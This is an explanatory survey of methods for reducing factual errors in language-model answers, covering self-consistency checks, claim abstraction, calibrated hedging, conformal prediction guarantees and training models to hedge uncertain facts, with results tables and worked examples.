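Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, managed without a search engine. Their software extracts a fact from a sentence, hides the last part, and has the model write the sentence again. If the two versions contradict each other, at least one must be false. A further prompt then removes only the conflicting detail. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the researcher William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. On the second try it gave 1960, so the revised sentence kept the country and dropped the date. (Freeman was born in 1957.)

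The procedure goes through the text three times and deletes any sentence that still produces a contradiction. With ChatGPT as both writer and editor, it removed 89.5% of the self-contradictions, and the number of sentences without contradictions stayed about the same. It used about 90 times as many tokens as writing the text. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't catch errors the model makes consistently, a limit it shares with the sampling scores in the previous section.

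Another early method comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues. The model drafts an answer and plans questions that would check it. It then answers each question separately, so that its other responses don't bias it, and writes a final version.

### Selective Abstraction, stage by stage

When a model doubts a claim and has no source to consult, it can also make the claim less specific. Goren and colleagues do this with a method called Selective Abstraction, in which the model that wrote the answer carries out every step, each in a new session.

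The model first splits its answer into claims, each consisting of an entity and one fact about it, as in "[Marie Curie] [was born in Warsaw, Poland]". In the experiments, biographies averaged about 50 claims. The model then receives the whole list in one prompt, writes at least one sentence of reasoning about each claim, and gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.

For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a sequence of vaguer versions. At each step, it takes the least certain detail and generalises it as little as possible. A date might go from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century". Each version must follow logically from the one before, and the sequence stops when the next version would contain almost no information. Goren and colleagues checked 582 such steps by hand and found 96.2% valid. The 22 flawed steps came from 150 sequences,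 so up to 15% of the sequences contained a flawed step.

The model scores all the versions of a claim together. The prompt includes the original claim's score and an instruction to score anything that follows from the claim at least as high. Edith Roke can't be more likely to have been born in 1887 than in the 1880s, but a model that scored the two claims separately might give 1887 the higher score. The drawback is that a vaguer version may score higher partly because of the instruction.

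The software then applies the selection rule from the first section, and the model writes a new text from the selected statements. The prompt instructs the model not to add facts and to leave out duplicates and statements with little content.

The biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, shows the process at two thresholds:

| | Draft | Threshold 75 | Threshold 98 |
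|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | August 4, 1899 | the 1890s | the 1890s |
| Ingrid Bergman | he directed her in *The Light of St. Mary* | he worked with her on a film | he collaborated with actresses |
| Death | August 11, 1993, aged 94 | August 11, 1993, aged 94 | he was "an older adult" |
| Claims that were wrong | 69.8% | 38.2% | 16.7% |
| Coverage | 100% | 68.2% | 17.9% |

Cukor did direct Bergman, in *Gaslight*, so making the claim vaguer turned a false statement into a true one. But he died in 1983, and the wrong date passed the threshold of 75 unchanged. Raising the threshold to 98 removes that error along with most of the biography.

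In the last stage, the model keeps the content of confident claims but rewrites all the prose around them, which weakens the argument that revision changes only what is doubtful. To measure the effect, Goren and colleagues had three AI judges compare 500 rewritten answers with the roughly 24,400 statements selected for them. By majority vote, 95.6% of the statements survived in full, 2.0% lost some detail, 2.1% were missing and 0.2% had a changed meaning.

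Editing claims separately can also remove something that another claim depends on. In ten biographies with 619 claims, Goren and colleagues found 114 cases where one claim needed another for context. Abstraction left only four of the dependent claims unclear. But a claim that seems clear can still mislead a reader. In an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research on the disease ALS, Qwen3-30B Thinking wrote that the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, only the $2.8 million remained, and a reader who took that for the total would be off by a factor of about forty.

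### What a vaguer claim is worth

Comparing abstraction with deletion requires a measure of how much information a claim keeps when it is made vaguer. The information weight from the first section measures this as the share of uncertainty (entropy) about who is meant that a claim removes, assuming everyone in the database is equally likely to be that person. With Wikidata's counts, "born in London" has a weight of 0.39 and "born in England" has a weight of 0.28, so replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's weight, while deleting the claim keeps none.

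Wikidata gives only rough counts because it leaves out most people and covers some groups better than others. When a human annotator estimated the counts for 100 claims, the resulting weights correlated well with those from Wikidata (0.80), but half differed by 0.05 or more.

Goren and colleagues' measure of risk may also favour abstraction. Coverage weights claims by how much information they carry, but risk counts every claim equally, so a true claim that says very little, such as "Cukor collaborated with performers", lowers the risk as much as an informative one. At the same coverage, an abstracted answer will usually contain more claims than a redacted one, each carrying less information, so it benefits more from equal counting. Weighting the errors by information too would be a stricter test.

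### Results against deletion and other kinds of rewriting

Goren and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2, its two open gpt-oss models, and two open Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models wrote the 183 FActScore biographies and answered 76 LongFact questions on 38 subjects. To label the claims, gpt-oss-120b searched Wikipedia and marked a claim wrong if it found no support. On 500 claims that people had also labelled, 92% of the claims it accepted were correct by their labels, and it accepted about 90% of the correct ones. Marking unsupported claims wrong may also favour abstraction, because a true but obscure detail counts as an error until the model replaces it with a vaguer claim that Wikipedia supports.

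They compared the method with seven alternatives:

- redaction of every claim below the threshold
- free rewriting, in which the model sees one low-scoring claim and its score and rewrites it however it likes
- self-revision, in which the model rereads its whole answer and removes or blurs whatever it doubts
- the same self-revision repeated up to four times
- Chain-of-Verification
- an instruction to match the level of detail to the model's certainty while writing
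- merging five sampled answers into one that is consistent with all of them

Redaction and free rewriting both use a threshold. Raising it lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, which traces out a curve. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Selective Abstraction reduced it by these amounts:

| Model | Against redaction, FActScore | Against redaction, LongFact | Against free rewriting, FActScore | Against free rewriting, LongFact |
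|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Abstraction beat redaction for every model on both benchmarks. This didn't depend on asking the model for its confidence. When the scores for gpt-oss-120b's biographies came from token probabilities instead, the reduction was 26.8%, almost the same as before.

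The smaller gains over free rewriting suggest that most of the benefit comes from replacing a doubtful claim instead of deleting it, and that the ordered sequence of versions adds a little more. That extra gain is also less certain. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. For gpt-oss-20b's biographies, the published interval of 16% to 23% doesn't contain the published result of 11.3%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat claims from the same answer as independent.

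Percentage reductions don't show how much error remains. The area fell from 11.6 to 7.5 for GPT-5.2's biographies and from 71.0 to 59.0 for gpt-oss-20b's, on a scale where 100 means every claim is wrong at every level of coverage. Revision made both models more reliable, but gpt-oss-20b's biographies were still too inaccurate to trust.

The other alternatives each give a single result instead of a curve, so Goren and colleagues compared their risk with that of Selective Abstraction at the same coverage. These are the average differences, in percentage points:

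| Alternative | Extra risk, FActScore | Extra risk, LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revision of the whole answer | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Self-revision, two rounds | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Instruction to match detail to certainty | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| Merging five sampled answers | 16.2 | 26.1 |

Whole-answer self-revision is the most serious competitor because it takes just one extra prompt. On LongFact, it did as well as Selective Abstraction with GPT-5.2 and 1.9 points better with gpt-oss-20b. On the biographies, it did worse with all five models. A second round of self-revision compared even less favourably with Selective Abstraction on average. Chain-of-Verification is designed to correct facts rather than make them less specific, so a comparison at equal coverage doesn't fully measure its abilities.

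Another experiment tested whether a prompt could replace the threshold. Goren and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, either while writing or while revising the whole answer. On 36 biographies, the three settings gave similar results, with no consistent fall in risk as the number rose. Scoring each claim and applying the threshold in software did give gradual control, and the operator can use labelled examples to set the threshold for a target error rate.

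Readers may still prefer the original answer. AI judges found the abstracted answers more useful when they came from the four open models, but usually chose the unrevised ones from GPT-5.2. The extra steps also make every answer slower.

### Matching the hedge to the score

A hedge can keep detail that abstraction gives up. "Roke was probably born in 1887" gives the reader the date and shows that it is uncertain. But "probably", "possibly" and "my guess is" suggest different odds, and people disagree about what the odds are. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents RALC, a method that chooses hedges according to how much confidence they convey. RALC corrects the confidence score, looks up hedges that match it, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

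**Correcting the score.** Raw scores tend to be too high. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the five models in the study were right 49% of the time, but the agreement among their sampled answers suggested a confidence of 81%. RALC reduces this gap with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to answers already marked right or wrong:

corrected score = σ(w × logit(raw score) + b)

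Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and σ is its inverse. The constants w and b come from the marked answers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, a raw score of 0.88 would become 0.62 and a raw score of 0.50 would become 0.38.

As long as w is positive, Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can improve their calibration but not their AUROC.

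RALC represents confidence as a beta distribution instead of a single number. The distribution's average is the confidence a typical reader would perceive, and a narrower distribution means readers agree more. Platt scaling shifts the average but not the parameter for agreement, because knowing which answers are right doesn't show how much readers should agree.

Yeh and colleagues used language models to collect hedges ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". GPT-OSS-20B put each one into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each, which gave up to 180 ratings per hedge. A beta distribution fitted to these ratings describes how people are likely to understand the hedge.

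Given a corrected score, the software picks the 30 hedging expressions with the closest averages. It narrows them to five by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one curve into the other. GPT-OSS-20B receives the five hedges with the original answer and rewrites the answer to convey the same level of confidence without changing its meaning.

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters. Besides TruthfulQA, they used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and SQuAD 2.0, which asks about a given passage. They fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The best confidence signal was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. With that signal, RALC had these effects on the confidence that the wording conveyed, averaged over the models:

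| Dataset | Reduction in calibration error | AUROC of original wording | AUROC when told to hedge | AUROC after RALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 45% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Telling a model to hedge when unsure usually made little difference to calibration. On TruthfulQA, it reduced GPT-OSS-20B's calibration error from 0.39 to 0.38, while RALC reduced it to 0.18. When Yeh and colleagues fitted RALC's correction on one dataset and applied it to another, calibration still improved on average in every combination.

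The gains in AUROC are smaller, and they come from the agreement among samples, which adds information missing from the original wording. When RALC used the tone of the original answer as its signal, AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and fell by 0.01 on the other two datasets. Such small changes are expected from a correction that preserves order. The rewritten answers give a reader a better idea of how often the model is wrong, but only a modest clue about which answers are wrong.

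RALC also made some results worse. Yeh and colleagues define faithfulness divergence, which estimates how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. It multiplies the change in their belief by how strongly they agreed beforehand, so it is highest for wrong answers that everyone would read as certain. On MMLU, GPT-OSS-20B's divergence rose from 0.58 to 1.12 when the signal was tone and to 1.33 when it was token probability. It fell slightly, to 0.56, when the signal was agreement among samples.

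The "readers" in these measurements are the same three small models that rated the hedges for the list. RALC therefore picks expressions that these models have already placed at the right level, which gives it an advantage over the plain instruction to hedge. The models' ratings correlated closely with human ones (0.85), but their prompt included human ratings of hedges from the same earlier study that supplied the test. An experiment with human readers would be more convincing.

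The results also cover only short answers. The prompts asked for at most one sentence, and on MMLU the original answer was just an option letter, so RALC had a single statement to hedge and could compare 20 replies to the same question. A biography with 50 claims would need a separate score for each claim. Its readers would also see many hedges in a row, but the list describes only how each expression sounds alone.

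## How the cut-off is chosen and what it can guarantee

Every revision method needs a rule for deciding which claims to change. The simplest rule revises a fixed share, such as the lowest-scoring 10%, and researchers have used it as a baseline to compare with training. In Edith Roke's biography, it would change one claim in ten, the year of death, and leave two errors uncorrected. Error rates also vary between answers. ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people had far more errors than those of famous people, so a share large enough for the obscure would change many correct claims about the famous.

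A hand-picked cut-off, such as a score of 0.5, changes many claims in a doubtful biography and few in a confident one. But the same cut-off can have different effects with different models. When Goren and colleagues applied Selective Abstraction to ten biographies with a threshold of 50 out of 100, gpt-oss-120b's answers kept 83.6% of their information and gpt-oss-20b's kept 46.6%. With a threshold of 80, about 64% of the claims were still wrong for both models, although a reader might expect at most 20%.

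The third rule uses labelled examples to set the threshold. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, collects answers whose claims someone has already checked, and computes the threshold that meets that rate. Supporters of revision see this control over the error rate as its distinctive strength, because a model trained to hedge has no such setting unless someone adds a score and a threshold to its output. Most versions of the rule use a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

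### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score, good or bad, into a decision rule with a known failure rate. In the "split" version, the labelled examples used to set the threshold (the calibration set) are separate from any data used to build the model. Suppose an operator wants at least 90% of biographies to contain no false claims. The error level, α, is then the permitted failure rate of 10%.

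1. For each calibration answer, find the critical threshold, which is the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, this is the score of the most confident false claim. For Roke it would be 0.80, because of the medal. For an answer with no false claims it is 0.
2. Sort the critical thresholds from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the cut-off for all new answers, where n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up:

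k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

With 19 calibration answers, k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. Suppose their critical thresholds are:

0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, **0.82**, 0.93

The cut-off is 0.82. If Roke's biography is now treated as a new answer, the method keeps four claims: she was a chemist, she was British, she worked on dyes and she studied in Manchester. All four are true, and they contain 38% of the original information.

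Adding the new answer's own critical threshold to the sorted list would make twenty positions. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to land in any of them. Using the 18th value as the cut-off removes all the new answer's false claims if its threshold lands in one of the first 18 positions, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The 17th value would give only 85%. This argument requires the answers to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the twenty is as likely as any other.

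Stricter targets quickly remove more of the answer. At an error level of 5%, k is 19, the cut-off rises to 0.93, and Roke's biography shrinks to "Roke was a chemist", which keeps 8% of the information. At 1%, k is 20, but there are only 19 values, so the operator must either delete everything or label at least 99 answers in total.

The argument does not require the scores to be calibrated or even informative, so random scores would also meet the target. But false claims would then often have the highest scores, so the critical thresholds would be high and little text would be kept. The quality of the scores determines how much text must be removed to meet the target.

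The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 19 calibration answers, about one set in twelve would produce a cut-off whose real success rate is below 80%. With 999, the real rate would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this procedure to text. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that were kept. They scored each claim by counting how many of five further samples contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. They labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. For one dataset, MATH, which consists of competition problems, they treated each step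 of a solution as a claim.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | Gain | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | about 25% | about 55 points | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 15 points | about 10% |

At a target of 80%, the method removed the birth date, birthplace and three award nominations from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. It kept his newspaper, his books on politics and his teaching. It removed about half the claims from most of the FActScore biographies, so it was not simply refusing to answer the hard prompts.

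To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the cut-off on one half and measuring on the other. On average, the success rate followed the target closely. It also had a standard deviation of about 0.09 between calibration sets, which is a lot for anyone who has only one set. (Each contained 25 answers.)

An all-correct target is hard to meet for long answers, since one false claim among fifty counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also proved a version that guarantees only that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is correct, but it gained little in their tests. Deleting claims causes a different problem in reasoning, where a true step may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

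### Choosing how vague to be

If an answer contains only one claim, deleting it leaves silence. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make such answers vaguer instead, and use labelled questions to decide how vague. Their method (CLC) has five steps:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model lists the distinct answers, and software counts how many samples match each.
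3. Starting from the most frequent answer, a language model adds the most similar remaining ones, which produces a series of ever larger sets, each containing the last.
4. A language model writes a claim for each set that fits every answer in it and, ideally, none outside it.
5. A calibration step chooses how many of the samples the set must cover.

The ten replies about Roke's birth year from the section on confidence scores would give these sets:

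| Answers in the set | Share of replies | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 60% | Roke was born in 1884 |
| 1884, 1887 | 90% | Roke was born in the 1880s |
| 1884, 1887, 1890 | 100% | Roke was born in the late nineteenth century |

The third step prioritises similarity over frequency. If a model's top answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it should add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because scattered answers are hard to sum up in one claim. In the fourth step, the prompt describes the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken, because the model tends to ignore the false ones if they are all presented as facts.

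Jiang, Liu and Van Durme use Learn-Then-Test, which tests each setting separately. For every level of coverage, it starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and accepts the level only if the labelled questions make that hypothesis implausible. Split conformal prediction fits less well here because it works best when a higher setting can only make an answer safer. A language model writes each vague claim freely, so the claim it writes for a larger set may be false even when the previous one was true.

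Suppose the target error rate is 40% and the calibration set has 200 labelled questions. At one level of vagueness, 70 of the answers are wrong. That is 35%, but a true error rate of 40% would produce a result at least this good about 8% of the time, so the level fails a test at 5%. At a vaguer level, 60 are wrong. A true error rate of 40% would produce a result at least that good only about 0.2% of the time, so this level passes. The operator uses the most specific level that passes. Testing many levels gives more chances for a lucky pass, so the procedure has to correct for this. The long-run error rate is then guaranteed to be below the target unless the calibration set was unrepresentative, and the chance of that is small and known.

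The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer and GPT-4o to write the vaguer claims. The first dataset was SimpleQA, short factual questions that OpenAI researchers selected to be hard for GPT-4. Half the questions were used for calibration. Accuracy on the other half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower edge, so the method was not making answers much vaguer than necessary. At the vaguer settings, the small Llama model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2% on SimpleQA.

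That comparison makes the method look better than it is. GPT-4o's score is for exact answers, while Jiang, Liu and Van Durme told their grader to accept any consistent generalisation, so a model asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby* could pass by replying "Somebody wrote it". The accuracy targets were also low, ranging from 5% to 45% in the first version of the paper.

On 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy again stayed within the guaranteed range and rose as the answers became vaguer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme also compared CLC with abstention, which means refusing to answer a question if the most frequent answer is too rare. CLC was far more accurate on SimpleQA. On Natural Questions, CLC's accuracy rose steadily as its answers became vaguer, but abstention's didn't rise steadily as more questions were refused. The comparison treats refusing 40% of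 the questions as equivalent to giving answers that cover 40% of the samples, but the two may not lose the same amount of information.

As the answers became more accurate, they also became vaguer and scored steadily lower on a separate measure, based on how surprising each claim would be to someone who knew only the question. But simply asking Llama to be less specific worked worse, because it tended to replace names with "someone" whatever level of confidence the prompt requested. CLC needs many samples and model calls for each question, so the researchers also trained a model to rewrite claims directly.

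### A threshold for single claims

Goren and colleagues calibrate Selective Abstraction on claims instead of whole answers. For each calibration claim, the model writes a sequence of increasingly vague versions, and a fact-checking agent labels every version. A claim's critical threshold is the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true. For example, Roke was born in 1884, so "1887" (0.40) and "the late 1880s" (0.45) are false and "the 1880s" (0.70) is true. The critical threshold is therefore 0.45. If the original claim is true, its critical threshold is 0. The algorithm then pools the critical thresholds from all the calibration answers, sorts them, and applies the same formula for k.

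Selective Abstraction's guarantee is much weaker than that of Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality at the same error level. With α at 10%, the target in conformal factuality is for nine biographies in ten to contain no errors. Selective Abstraction's target allows one claim in ten to be wrong, which is five errors in a biography of fifty claims. It can also keep more text because its target is weaker.

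The theorem behind the algorithm has two further gaps. It counts a deleted claim as a success, since a deleted claim can't be false, so the share of errors among the claims a reader sees may be above α. The theorem also assumes that claims are exchangeable, but claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so fifty claims from one biography give the operator much less information than fifty claims from fifty biographies. A calibration set of 55 biographies has roughly 2,750 claims. If they were independent, they would be enough to estimate a 20% error rate to within about 1.5 points, but the real uncertainty must be considerably larger.

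Goren and colleagues tested the algorithm 100 times for each of their five models on each benchmark, drawing a fresh 30% of the prompts for calibration each time. Averaged over the 500 runs per benchmark, the error rate was close to the target at every setting. Individual runs varied, which they attribute to the small datasets. The average also pools models of very different accuracy, so an error rate above the target for one model could be offset by a rate below it for another.

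### An average can hide the hard questions

A 90% guarantee holds on average over the whole mix of questions. If half of them concern famous people and succeed 98% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the other half succeed only 82% of the time. A reader who asks about an obscure chemist gets the lower rate without knowing it.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured this with GPT-3.5-Turbo biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, sorted by how many views their pages received in a month. With a single cut-off, the success rate varied with popularity and fell short for people who probably appeared little in the model's training data. To fix this, they computed the cut-off from features of the prompt, using a regression that predicts a high quantile of the critical threshold instead of its average. The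 guarantee then holds within each group the operator specifies. This method keeps more claims about popular subjects than the single cut-off did, and fewer about obscure ones.

Without further assumptions, no method can provide the same guarantee for every individual question unless its answers are no longer useful. The operator has to choose the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover any group the operator leaves out.

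Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee level vary between questions. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost everything. Their system sets the level for each medical question to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the reader. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual success rates well. This seems more honest than a fixed level, though a patient may not know what to do with a paragraph that has a 63% chance of being free of errors.

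Better scores also keep more claims. At a fixed 90% guarantee, a learned combination of four confidence scores kept 39% of the claims in medical answers, compared with 24% for counting samples alone. On the biographies, the scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues changed the target to at most three false claims per answer.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) also replaces the global threshold with one that depends on the prompt, and bounds how far the result can differ from the target when the calibration set is limited. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a separate guarantee for each group, but acknowledges that a valid filter may keep too few claims to be useful.

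### Labels, changed conditions and empty answers

The guarantee is about correctness as defined by the calibration labels. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by separating the confidence score, which ranks the claims, from a second function that labels each claim as true or not. In Cherian and colleagues' medical data, GPT-3.5-Turbo served as the second function, comparing claims with reference answers partly written by language models.

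Labeling errors matter most when the target error rate is low. Goren and colleagues' fact-checking agent rejects about a tenth of true claims, so a flawless biography would appear to be roughly 10% wrong. If an operator set a target of 5%, the algorithm would make true claims vaguer or delete them until the agent could confirm enough of what was left.

The guarantee also no longer holds when new answers differ from the calibration answers, as they will if the operator changes the model or users start asking about other topics. Goren and colleagues calibrated on LongFact and tested on biographies. The error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact.

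Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, got less reassuring results. They studied models that receive a reference text along with the question. They first set the cut-off for Qwen3-4B using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 output. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on MATH. Some scores still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they didn't meet it consistently with other models.

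In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods written by another model. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of replaced claims grew. This shift is severe because the falsehoods had to be convincing enough for a model to treat as its own claims, but a confident misconception affects a score in much the same way.

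Chen and colleagues also point out that an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. They propose reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, how many of those are free of errors, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, because an operator who looks only at the success rate can't tell a careful filter from one that deletes everything. When they tried to repair the damage from the planted falsehoods by making a quarter of the claims false in the calibration answers as well as the test answers, the success rate returned to its target, but far more of the answers were empty.

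## The case for training the model to handle its own uncertainty

Revision corrects answers one at a time. A pipeline can delete a wrong date from a biography, but the model may write the same date just as confidently the next time someone asks about that person, and the pipeline will have to find it again. Liu and Wang (2026) object in *Think Through Uncertainty* that revision adds processing to every answer without making the model more aware of its own uncertainty. A model trained to handle its uncertainty can hedge or omit a claim as it writes.

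Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most confidence scores measure how consistent a model is, not whether it is right. The scores also don't agree with one another. When Qwen2.5-32B answered a set of science questions, only about 15% of the answers that semantic entropy put in its most uncertain tenth were also in P(True)'s most uncertain tenth. One remedy they propose is to reward models during training for stating their confidence accurately.

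Training can use information that a sampling score lacks, because someone has checked the training claims against outside sources. A training example can therefore label a birth year as false even if the model repeats it in every sample. This helps with people who aren't in the training data only if the model can learn an internal sign that distinguishes its misconceptions from its knowledge.

### Missing and misplaced hedges

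Simply telling a model to admit doubt has worked badly. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from 2023 and 2024 prompts that listed the facts to cover, such as a film's director and running time, and told them to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. They also asked each model for each fact separately, five times, and counted the fact as unknown to that model if all five replies were wrong. In long answers, no model hedged more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. GPT-4 had the highest rate, yet only 13.8% of the facts it hedged were unknown to it. Newer models may do better. In further tests, training improved hedging more than prompting did. Training on long answers also helped with short ones, but training on short answers didn't help with long ones.

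GPT-4's two figures illustrate the two problems that Yang and colleagues set out to fix with LoGU, the training method whose measures of factual accuracy (FA) and uncertain accuracy (UA) appeared in the first section. A model shows "uncertainty suppression" when it states doubtful claims as plain facts, and "uncertainty misalignment" when it hedges things it could have answered correctly.

### How LoGU builds its training answers

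LoGU makes its examples from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model that will receive the training answers a prompt, such as a request for a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia or search results.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the claims as hedges, following patterns such as "I am not sure when".
4. GPT-4o joins the claims into a new answer.

Each original answer yields a good version, which hedges false claims and keeps the true ones, and a bad version, which does the reverse. To keep the text readable, a cap limits hedges to a share α of the claims, which Yang and colleagues set at 20%. For the good version:

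number of hedges = the smaller of (α / (1 − α)) × true claims, and false claims

Edith Roke's biography has seven true claims and three false ones. The cap is 0.25 × 7, or 1.75, so one or two of the false claims become hedges. As the paper defines the good version, the remaining false claims drop out altogether. The bad version works the same way with the roles swapped:

| Version | Stated outright | Hedged |
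|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 true claims | 1 or 2 false claims |
| Original | 7 true and 3 false claims | none |
| Bad | 3 false claims | at most 1 true claim |

The versions therefore differ in accuracy as well as in which claims are hedged. A model trained on them could learn to state fewer falsehoods without learning much about hedging.

Training has two stages. The first, which targets suppression, is supervised fine-tuning on about 38,000 good versions. The second targets misalignment and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to about 24,000 pairs, in which the good version beats the original and the original beats the bad version. For each pair, DPO minimises this loss:

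loss = −log σ(β × (shift for better answer − shift for worse answer))

An answer's shift is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the first-stage model. Both shifts start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the first-stage model.

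Yang and colleagues wanted to change how the model expresses the limits of its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. They adjusted only the attention layers, because earlier research had linked stored facts to other layers. The two stages together took less than four hours on eight GPUs.

### What the training changed

| Model | Dataset | FA, untrained | FA, first stage | FA, both stages | UA, both stages |
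|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 38.8% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B | LongFact | 86.2% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-7B | WildHallu | 71.5% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Biographies | 51.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-8B | LongFact | 85.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B | WildHallu | 74.4% | 78.9% | 86.0% | 52.8% |

(WildHallu asks about people, places and things that real users have mentioned to chatbots.)

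FA rose most on biographies, where the untrained models made the most mistakes, though the trained models also stated fewer correct facts. For Llama3-8B's biographies, the first stage alone was no better than prompting the model with ten pairs of example answers, with and without hedges, which gave an FA of 60.6%.

A model that hedged at random would get a UA roughly equal to the share of facts it doesn't know. On biographies, 61% of Mistral's claims were wrong and a plain instruction to hedge already gave a UA of 76.6%, so the 80.7% in the UA column is less impressive than it looks. On LongFact, only 14% of its claims were wrong and the instruction gave 29.9%, so 54.6% is a larger improvement, though nearly half the hedges still concerned facts the model could supply when asked directly.

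Training also made the hedges more specific. Prompting tended to produce general hedges, such as a lack of detailed information about someone's early life, and the answer could still give the wrong birth date. After both stages of training, 26% of Mistral's hedges and 39% of Llama's were about dates. In one example, the original answer gave the right birth year for Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, but named the wrong parents. The model hedged the birth year after the first stage, but after the second it stated the year and hedged the identity of his parents.

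Training with DPO alone had mixed results, although Yang and colleagues say it severely hurts performance. Skipping the first stage raised FA on biographies, to 68.7% for Mistral and 74.8% for Llama, but lowered UA on all three datasets for both models. One would expect this if the DPO pairs mostly teach a model to avoid false claims, while the first stage helps it hedge the right ones.

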